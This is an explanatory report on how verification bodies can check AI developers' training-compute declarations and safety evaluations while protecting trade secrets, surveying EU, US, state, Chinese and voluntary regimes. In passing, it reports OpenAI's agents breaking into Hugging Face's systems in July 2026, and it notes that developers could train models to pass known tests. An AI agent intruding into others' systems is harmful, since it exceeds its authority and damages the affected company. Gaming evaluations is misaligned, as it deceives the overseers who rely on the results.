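# Bodies for verifying AI developers' compute reports and safety evaluations while protecting commercial secrets

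## What a verification body checks and what developers want to keep secret

A verification body checks whether a company or state has kept its commitments and reports what it finds. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for civilian nuclear programmes, and audit firms do something similar for company accounts. In artificial intelligence (AI), the commitments mostly concern how much computing power a developer used to train a model and whether the developer tested that model for dangerous capabilities. Some developers have promised to report on these matters, and some must by law.

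Much of the demand for checking comes from competition. Companies that accept a rule want their rivals to be bound by it too, and a government may refuse to restrain its own companies unless it can see other governments restraining theirs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, describes verification as showing one actor that another is keeping to agreed rules. Its researchers add that an ideal scheme would protect both actors' most important secrets. Most of the difficulty comes from protecting those secrets.

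Verification is narrower than evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true, and gives a training compute figure as an example. It uses "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that built it. A verification body may need to do both, since one way to check a developer's test result is to run the test again.

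### Training compute and safety evaluations

An AI model consists largely of numbers, known as parameters or weights. Training adjusts them step by step as a computer runs the model over a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed. Their example is the Nvidia A100, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy roughly 10,000 such chips for a year.

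A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, above which a developer has to report to a government, test its model, or both. Heim and Koessler defend these thresholds on several grounds. More compute generally produces a more capable model, which can do more damage if misused. A developer can easily calculate the total and can estimate it before training starts, so a duty can apply before the model exists. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold doesn't affect small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million in chip rental, assuming a rental price they call optimistic.

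The physical side of compute matters at least as much to a verification body. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that large-scale training needs large clusters of chips in data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

Compute is still only a rough measure of danger. Training compute correlates with a model's loss (roughly, its error at prediction), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but Heim and Koessler acknowledge that all three correlations are imperfect. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise describes compute as less closely tied to risk than capability is, though easier to measure. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute thresholds used only as an "initial filter" to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

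That closer look is a safety evaluation, which tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards work. An evaluator might grade how well a model helps with the steps towards a biological weapon, set it to break into a simulated network, or try to persuade it to comply with a harmful request. Checking an evaluation is less exact than checking a compute total. A compute figure is right or wrong within some margin, but a claim that a model is safe to release depends on which tests the developer chose, how hard the testers pushed the model, and what they counted as a pass.

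Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make claims about the risk of humanity losing control of AI systems that are precise enough for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks outside investigators would do better to produce new evidence about this risk than to audit existing statements. This seems right about loss of control, which nobody has a settled method of measuring. It applies less to narrower claims, such as that a named model got a stated score on a named test, which a verification body can usefully check.

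### From declaration to publication

The work runs through six steps.

1. Declaration. The developer states what it did: a training compute total, say, or the results of a test.
2. Access. The developer lets the body see some of what lies behind the declaration, such as computer logs, chips, the model itself or members of staff.
3. Checking. The body compares what it has seen with the declaration, and looks for anything the declaration left out.
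4. Confidential deliberation. Authorised members weigh the evidence, argue over it and write drafts that nobody else sees.
5. Finding. The body settles on a conclusion, which may be that it could not tell.
6. Publication. The body releases some version of the finding to outsiders, often after redaction, which is the removal of specified information.

According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a verifier has to confirm that declared uses of compute were as described and that there is no undeclared use, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. The second check is needed because an accurate declaration can still omit an important training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists similar goals: locate the chips, verify that known chips are not running a large training run, and verify that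 model evaluations are authentic.

Secrecy can limit a verifier's work at any of the six steps. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms. At the access step, the investigators were limited to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, which restricted what they could find out. At the publication step, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, which restricted only what others could learn from them.

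Findings may also go unpublished. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials told the US government's AI testing centre in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews. In August the administration told a handful of technology firms that it would not publish its new framework for voluntary reviews either. Semafor reported that people in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing might not join the reviews because they knew too little about them.

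### Who has to be convinced

The same evidence will not suit all three audiences for a verification body's findings: the rival company or state, the regulator, and the public.

A rival that has held itself back because of the finding has the most to lose if the finding is false. It will suspect the developer, and quite possibly the developer's government, so it needs evidence against deliberate deception and hidden compute. It may not need much detail. "No training run above the limit" could be enough if the rival trusts how the body reached that answer. However, audits cannot yet justify that much trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits, of which only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. They judge the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now.

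A regulator needs actual figures and the records behind them, because it has to decide whether a duty applies and whether the developer has met it, and defend that decision if the developer challenges it. Disclosing this information to a regulator is safer than disclosing it to a rival, because the law can bind the regulator's staff to confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and summarised or redacted versions to everyone else.

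"Everyone else" includes outside scientists, and Cotra argues that they need more than a verdict. They should be able to read the evidence and interpret it themselves, which would also help them tell a competent evaluator from one that is too friendly with the company it examines. She accepts that some redaction of intellectual property is unavoidable. She also observes that competitors learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, since sharing details privately is socially and legally hard. Withholding details from rivals may therefore keep them from adopting those methods, but a description detailed enough for another company to copy a safety method may also help it copy the product.

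### Commercial, dangerous and state secrets

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a January 2026 case in which a US federal court dismissed the claim of a woman who had developed ideas while using OpenAI's public AI tool. The court found that sharing them with a party that had no duty to keep them confidential was inconsistent with reasonable measures to maintain secrecy. The ruling does not bind other courts and did not concern inspectors, but by the same reasoning, a developer might weaken its own legal position if it opened its records to a verification body that had no duty of confidentiality. Developers rely on trade secret law partly because they have few alternatives. Schliep (2026), in *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular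 Safeguard*, reports attorneys' view that AI technologies have relatively little other intellectual property protection.

Developers protect roughly six things. The weights come first, because anyone who copies them has the model. The architecture is how the parameters are arranged, including how many there are. Training data and algorithmic methods (how the developer chooses data and runs training) would let a rival build a comparable model. Total compute reveals the scale of the effort. Developers also hold customer data on behalf of other people, and owe them privacy whatever the data's commercial value.

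Developers have reason to fear that inspections could leak their secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that people have worked out some of a model's characteristics, extracted training data, and trained imitations on its answers just by sending it queries. An inspector with deeper access could presumably do more.

Some information should be protected even if no company would lose money by its release. Brundage and colleagues mention that developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because publishing them might help someone do so. The verifier can hold such secrets too, since a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain that knowledge, as Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification*. He adds that a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass, which is a separate reason for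 keeping tests from the developer.

Leaks are more serious when they expose state secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even revealing a computing site's location or capacity could give away strategically sensitive information. In confidential computing, a chip runs agreed code on data that stays hidden. Harack thinks existing methods of doing this are probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

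Different reasons for secrecy therefore justify different restrictions. A commercial secret needs protection from competitors, so a cleared inspector with no ties to a rival can see it. Knowledge that could help someone build a weapon must stay out of the published report, no matter who owns it and even if the developer consents to its release. A state secret may also have to be kept from the inspector, if the inspector answers to another government. A body that treats all confidential information as one category cannot tell when a developer invokes public safety to protect its market position.

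### What a single number gives away

An outsider can learn a good deal from the total compute figure, even though it contains no code or data and looks like the most harmless item on the developer's list.

Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments on which a language model trains. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so total compute C is approximately 6ND. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split of a fixed budget between size and data. They concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, and their results yield a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives

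C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and so N ≈ √(C / 120).

If a developer reports 10^26 FLOP, N is about 900 billion parameters and D is about 18 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' projection is close to this, at 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP and 21.2 trillion tokens for a model of one trillion parameters.

The weak point is the figure of 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives ratios of only about 1 to 2 for older models such as GPT-3, and about 1,900 for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Developers often train a small model for far longer than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run once customers are using it. For the same reported 10^26 FLOP, the arithmetic then gives very different models:

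| Tokens per parameter | A model with about this ratio | Implied parameters | Implied training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | GPT-3 | 3.1 trillion | 5 trillion |
| 20 | Chinchilla (Hoffmann and colleagues' test model) | 910 billion | 18 trillion |
| 200 | none given | 290 billion | 58 trillion |
| 1,900 | Llama 3 8B | 94 billion | 180 trillion |

The ratios differ more than a thousandfold, but the implied size varies only by a factor of about 33 because N depends on the square root of the ratio. An outsider might discount the last row, which would need nearly twelve times as many tokens as Llama 3 8B used, but the middle rows remain plausible. A formula that *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) fits to the Chinchilla results implies that a model trained at 200 tokens per parameter has a loss only about 3 per cent higher than one trained at 20 with the same compute, so a developer loses little performance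 by departing from the rule. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that the best ratio is lower for higher-quality data.

There are further reasons for caution. Hoffmann and colleagues derived their rule from models of up to 16 billion parameters, had only two comparable runs at large scale, and suspected they might still be overestimating the best model size for large compute budgets. Many models also use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these the formula estimates only that fraction. If the reported compute total includes later fine-tuning, the pre-training run used less compute than the total.

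The compute total alone therefore gives a rough range for the number of parameters, but it reveals much more when combined with other disclosures. If the developer has elsewhere mentioned training on 15 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb is no longer needed, and N = C / 6D gives about 1.1 trillion parameters. If the developer had stated only that the total exceeded 10^26, it would have revealed much less, and a regulator might still have been able to tell that a duty applied.

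### Where the proof is the secret

The evidence that would convince an outsider is often what the developer most wants to keep secret. If someone doubts the reported 10^26, for example, the developer could show the parameter count, the token count, the training code and the logs of the run. A competent checker could use these to test the total, but a rival who saw them would learn directly what it would otherwise have to infer.

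What a verification body checks overlaps with what developers want to keep secret. Baker and colleagues write that, whatever the rule, much of the work of verification is identifying which models, data and code a developer used, so that someone can run tests on them. They single out the same three things as sensitive information when they define confidentiality.

Disputes already arise when information relevant to a model's risk is also something the company regards as crucial intellectual property. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person with knowledge of past dealings with the AI companies describes arguments and redactions over such information.

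How much secrecy hinders a verifier depends on what the verifier is trying to establish. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits in which they varied the auditor's access, data and computing power. Extra queries and computing power helped the auditor more than access to the model's internals when it was estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive when the auditor was trying to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to some other input as its real answer. Both results come from small models that the researchers built for the purpose, and may not carry over to the largest systems. If they do, secrecy hinders a verifier most when it has reason to doubt the developer's honesty.

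## Who can demand reports today, and what they must keep confidential

A verification body needs either a legal power to demand information or an agreement with the developer. As of December 2026, few bodies have powers that go beyond receiving documents, and the European Union has the broadest powers. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws centered on published safety documents. China requires developers to file with a regulator before they offer certain services to the public.

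Several of these laws mention training compute, but usually only to define which developers they cover. A developer can comply with most of them without telling anyone how much compute it used.

### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so a company planning a very large run has to notify before the run ends. The notice must include enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. The Commission then publishes a list of such models, subject to trade secret protection. Outsiders can learn from the list that a model passed 10^25 FLOP, but not by how much.

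The full compute figure goes in a technical file. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a standard form for this file, which covers the model's architecture and size, its training data, and the compute and energy used. The developer keeps the file for at least ten years but doesn't have to publish it. The developer gives it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

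The form comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that gives developers one way to show they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still have to comply with the Act, but they can show this in other ways.

Safety evaluations get much fuller treatment than compute. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report contains all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, explains how the developer ran and scored each test, and includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office can ask for many more. Officials can read these samples to see what the model did and judge whether the score was fair, which a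 table of scores would not allow, but they rely on the developer to do the sampling.

The Model Report also covers some of developers' most closely guarded secrets. It must describe in general terms the techniques the company intends to use to develop the model over the next six months. If a new architecture makes training much more efficient, and this changes the risks, the Office should receive a summary of it. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it to, so it cannot withhold anything from the Office on grounds of commercial secrecy.

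Signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information first.

Developers can accept such broad disclosure to the Office partly because Article 78 of the Act obliges officials, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code. They must also request only the data they strictly need. The duty to protect secrets does not apply where EU trade secrets law permits disclosure, for instance to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Article 78 also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately. An international verification body might one day depend on that provision.

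Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce these duties. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If these are not enough to establish whether the developer has complied, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

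These powers suit checking a safety evaluation, because the Office can rerun the test. They are less suited to checking compute, because Articles 91 and 92 deal with documents and models, and neither mentions entering a data centre to count chips. If a developer left a training run out of its notification, the Office would have to learn of it some other way.

### The US federal government

The United States once came close to collecting compute reports directly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to demand information from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report quarterly on their training plans, the security of their model weights and their safety test results.

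The proposal also covered anyone who owned a computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second, whether or not the owner had declared a training run. At full speed, such a cluster could complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Officials could have compared a register of these clusters with the declared runs to look for undeclared compute. The Defense Production Act restricts publication of confidential information gathered under it, so these reports would mostly have stayed inside the government. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

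On 2 June 2026, Trump issued his own order on reviewing models, Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It does not mention training compute. It directs agencies to build a classified set of tests for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

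Under the order, those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", a group that the developer and the government choose together, though news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. Agencies could therefore see a model well before the public does. EY's *Executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security"* (2026) notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that several developers had already agreed in May to give early access to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre.

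The order calls for nondisclosure terms, protection of developers' intellectual property, and safeguards against leaks by insiders. It does not commit to publishing any findings. It also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

Still, a developer might not feel free to refuse. In June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, as Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. It then worked with the company on the models' security before allowing their release. The June order did not create that power, but developers deciding whether to volunteer a model presumably know about it.

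The classified tests might also conflict with the EU's rules. An American developer whose model did badly on one might not be allowed to share the result with the AI Office, and the Code's exception for national security law would permit the omission. The AI Office would then receive a Model Report without the most important result.

#### The withheld review framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design a framework with developers that would set out the details of the reviews. The White House finished the framework in August and kept it private, and the order does not require publication. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, which relied on three unnamed sources, only participating companies will see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on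 10 September, and it appears to have remained so through early December.

Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the 4 August meeting where officials presented the framework. Forlini's sources say that a variety of smaller companies also came. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers, who release their model weights for anyone to download, were largely absent.

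Twenty-eight organisations asked the president in a letter on 9 September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that confidentiality or national security might require keeping some parts secret, but argued that the government has a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure. They wrote that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them capture their regulator. They also wanted Congress to see the framework while drafting its own legislation.

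The letter's main argument seems right, because the usual case for commercial secrecy hardly applies here. Model weights are trade secrets, but a general list of what companies submit and how officials protect it shouldn't reveal any. The government could publish everything except the classified cyber tests, keeping those secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. Outsiders currently cannot tell what a federal review involved, so hearing that a model has been through one gives them little assurance, even if the reviewers did excellent work.

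#### The White House Accord

On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. It is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

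The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three controls.

Under the Accord's auditor clause, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The clause doesn't require the auditor to confirm a compute total or judge whether the controls are adequate, so a weak control that works as designed could meet this standard. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to send the findings to the government or publish them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord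 doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories again on 3 December and set some dates. Each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. Auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they audit against are in place.

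The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set common standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Competitors who need to compare safety methods may therefore have legal as well as commercial reasons to share less information.

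#### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring, its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and two other senior officials. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The Force will consult companies and other groups, but its announced tasks do not include inspecting developers.

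Ferguson's own agency, the FTC, has more legal power over developers. It enforces consumer protection and competition law, and is investigating several leading AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the agency will compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. The FTC Act bars the agency from publishing trade secrets it obtains this way. Such an investigation could expose a false claim about safety testing, but it responds to suspected wrongdoing and does not routinely check every declaration.

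In June, two House members released a draft bill that would require third-party audits of frontier developers and, for three years, override state laws on model development. EY thought it unlikely that any sweeping federal law would pass in 2026. Until one does, state laws are the main source of binding reporting duties in the United States.

### California, New York and Illinois

The first law was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in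 a single incident.

The company also publishes a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report summarises the company's risk assessments and their results, and states the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to include the model's training compute. Publishing a report at most implies that the model passed the threshold.

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the original text for five years. Developers need nobody's approval to redact. Readers can see whether the stated reason is commercial or about a danger to the public, but they cannot check whether it is true. If a dispute reaches court within the five years, the original should still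 exist.

Developers report some information only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. Only staff with a specific need to know may read these. Developers also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request. From 2027 the Office is to publish an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year. The law covers so few developers that the Office may struggle to give much detail without revealing which company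 was involved.

California relies partly on employees to report what developers leave out. The Act bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from telling the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. It also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. These provisions could catch a developer that lies, but only if an insider reports it or other evidence emerges. The law firm Akerman says neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer follows its own framework.

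Two further California bills concern those who would do the checking. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. SB 813 originally proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits. Crowell & Moring report that in autumn 2026 California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. Validation would help a regulator or a rival company decide whose audit to believe, but it does not by itself give the auditor a right to enter anyone's premises.

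New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, far less time than California allows. The Act also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and the office will issue annual reports.

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit. Its governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and an audit begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An independent auditor will then check each year whether a large developer follows its own stated protocols. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, as in New York (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

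The most useful part of the Illinois law is the access it gives an outside auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

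The state may see less than the auditor does. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, after an audit the developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and five years afterwards. An official who doubts the audit would have to start from the public redacted copy, unless the attorney general obtained the original during an investigation.

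This arrangement may suit a developer that doesn't trust state agencies with its secrets, but the state learns about any deception only if the auditor spots it. The audit also checks only whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer that promises little can comply easily.

### China

China regulates AI services more than training runs. Under its interim measures on generative AI, which have applied since August 2023, companies whose public services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and make a filing with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, leads the system. Much of the assessment concerns content that Chinese law prohibits, such as incitement to subvert the state, so passing it is weak evidence that a model couldn't help someone build a weapon.

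Besides reading the filing, the authorities can inspect a service under Article 19 of the measures. The provider must then explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its data-labelling rules and how its algorithms work, and give technical support. Officials and institutions involved in the inspection must keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential. The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not the assessments behind them.

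On paper these inspection powers are among the strongest anywhere, though companies and courts are less able than in Europe to challenge how officials use them. The measures set no FLOP threshold and do not apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the public in China, so a very large model for internal use could fall outside the filing system.

### Voluntary international reporting

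At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to tell the public how they manage severe risks, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agreed to give "trusted actors", including their home governments or an appointed body, the more detailed information that they withheld from the public.

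The idea is sensible because confidential information can still go to selected readers instead of being withheld from everyone. But the companies decide what is disproportionate and which actors to trust, and the commitments set up no body to check whether the companies have shared anything. Sharing information with a home government is also a poor way to reassure a foreign rival.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has run a voluntary reporting framework since February 2025. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, and the OECD publishes the answers. Using the same questions for every company makes the answers easier to compare, but companies have no reason to include secrets in answers that will be published. The OECD also has no power to inspect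 the companies.

### Staff and money

A legal right to test a model is of little use without people who can do the testing. The US and UK governments have specialist testing institutes, but neither institute can compel a developer to cooperate. Congress set aside up to $10 million in its 2024 budget for the US institute that became CAISI. The UK AI Security Institute reported funding of about £66 million a year in 2025, perhaps eight or nine times as much. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and CAISI can draw on its parent agency's wider resources, but these differences are too small to explain the gap.

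Even the British budget is small compared with what developers spend. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of a single training run of 10^26 FLOP at $70 million, seven times the American budget. An institute doesn't need to repeat a training run to evaluate the finished model, but with so much less money it will usually depend on developers for free access and computing power.

The AI Office has stronger legal powers but may struggle to hire. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They cited the UK institute as a model and credited its higher pay and active recruitment for attracting specialists from leading AI companies. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models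 might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. If the Commission keeps that threshold, its staff could have to read many reports about fairly ordinary models.

### Who can inspect and who only receives documents

| Body | What it receives | Can it inspect or test? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Notifications and Model Reports; technical files on request | Yes, including the model and source code | A list of models and some summaries |
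| US agencies under the June 2026 order | Early access to models | Only if the developer volunteers | No guaranteed findings |
| FTC | Testimony and documents for an investigation | It can compel records | Whatever it releases, without trade secrets |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Whatever the company lets them see | Depends on the company | No guaranteed findings |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and risk summaries | No clear mechanism | Aggregated reports, plus developers' own redacted documents |
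| New York oversight office | Incident reports and filings | No clear mechanism | Annual reports, plus developers' own documents |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | All material reasonably necessary, unredacted | Yes, for compliance with the developer's own framework | A summary and a redacted report |
| Chinese regulators | Filings and security assessments | Yes, for services offered to the public | Lists of registered services |
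| UK AI Security Institute | Access to models | Only if the developer agrees | Whatever it is able to publish |
| OECD | Answers to a questionnaire | No | The answers |

Of the government bodies covered here, only the AI Office and the Chinese regulators have a standing legal power to examine a developer's technology over its objections. Illinois will also require developers to give access, but to a private auditor. The American and British institutes may well have more practical experience testing the newest models than either regulator, but a developer can end their access by withdrawing its consent.

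The right to inspect a known model also does little to reveal undeclared training runs, and none of these regimes gives a verification body a routine power to search data centres for them. The abandoned American rule would have come closest, through its register of large clusters. For now, a regulator checking a compute declaration has to rely mainly on the developer's own records.

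## Checking a report of training compute

A regulator that has to rely on a developer's records can still calculate training compute in two ways, from the model and from the chips that trained it, and compare the results. The two calculations use different records, so a developer that falsifies one figure has to falsify several others to match.

### Counting from the model and from the chips

The model-based count uses the formula C ≈ 6ND, which allows six operations for every parameter and every training token. The chip-based count multiplies four numbers:

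C = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It stays well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a large model it released in July 2024, for anyone to try both. According to Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

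6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is also the total that Meta reports. The model card, an information sheet that accompanies the weights, puts the training time at 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. An H100 can perform up to about 989 trillion operations per second at the numerical precision Meta used, and Meta's paper gives a utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. Taking 40 per cent,

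(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Over the whole reported range of utilisation, the chip-based count is 10 to 25 per cent higher than the model-based count.

Most of the gap probably comes from lost time. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch and reports only that useful training took up more than 90 per cent of the time. The utilisation figure covers chips that are busy training, but the chip-hours presumably include restarts. The two counts would agree if utilisation averaged about 35 per cent over all the chip-hours, and losing a tenth of the time would reduce 38 per cent to roughly that. The chip-hours may also include later fine-tuning, and 6ND leaves out some of the arithmetic for relating each token to earlier ones, which adds a few per cent.

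A developer and a verifier will also get different totals for the same run if they define utilisation differently. Chips often repeat earlier calculations during training because this is quicker than fetching stored results. Baker and colleagues explain that "model" utilisation counts each operation once, while "hardware" utilisation includes the repeats.

The choice of method makes little difference for Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the EU's 10^25 threshold and below California's 10^26 by either method. But it could decide whether the law applies to a model within 25 per cent of a threshold.

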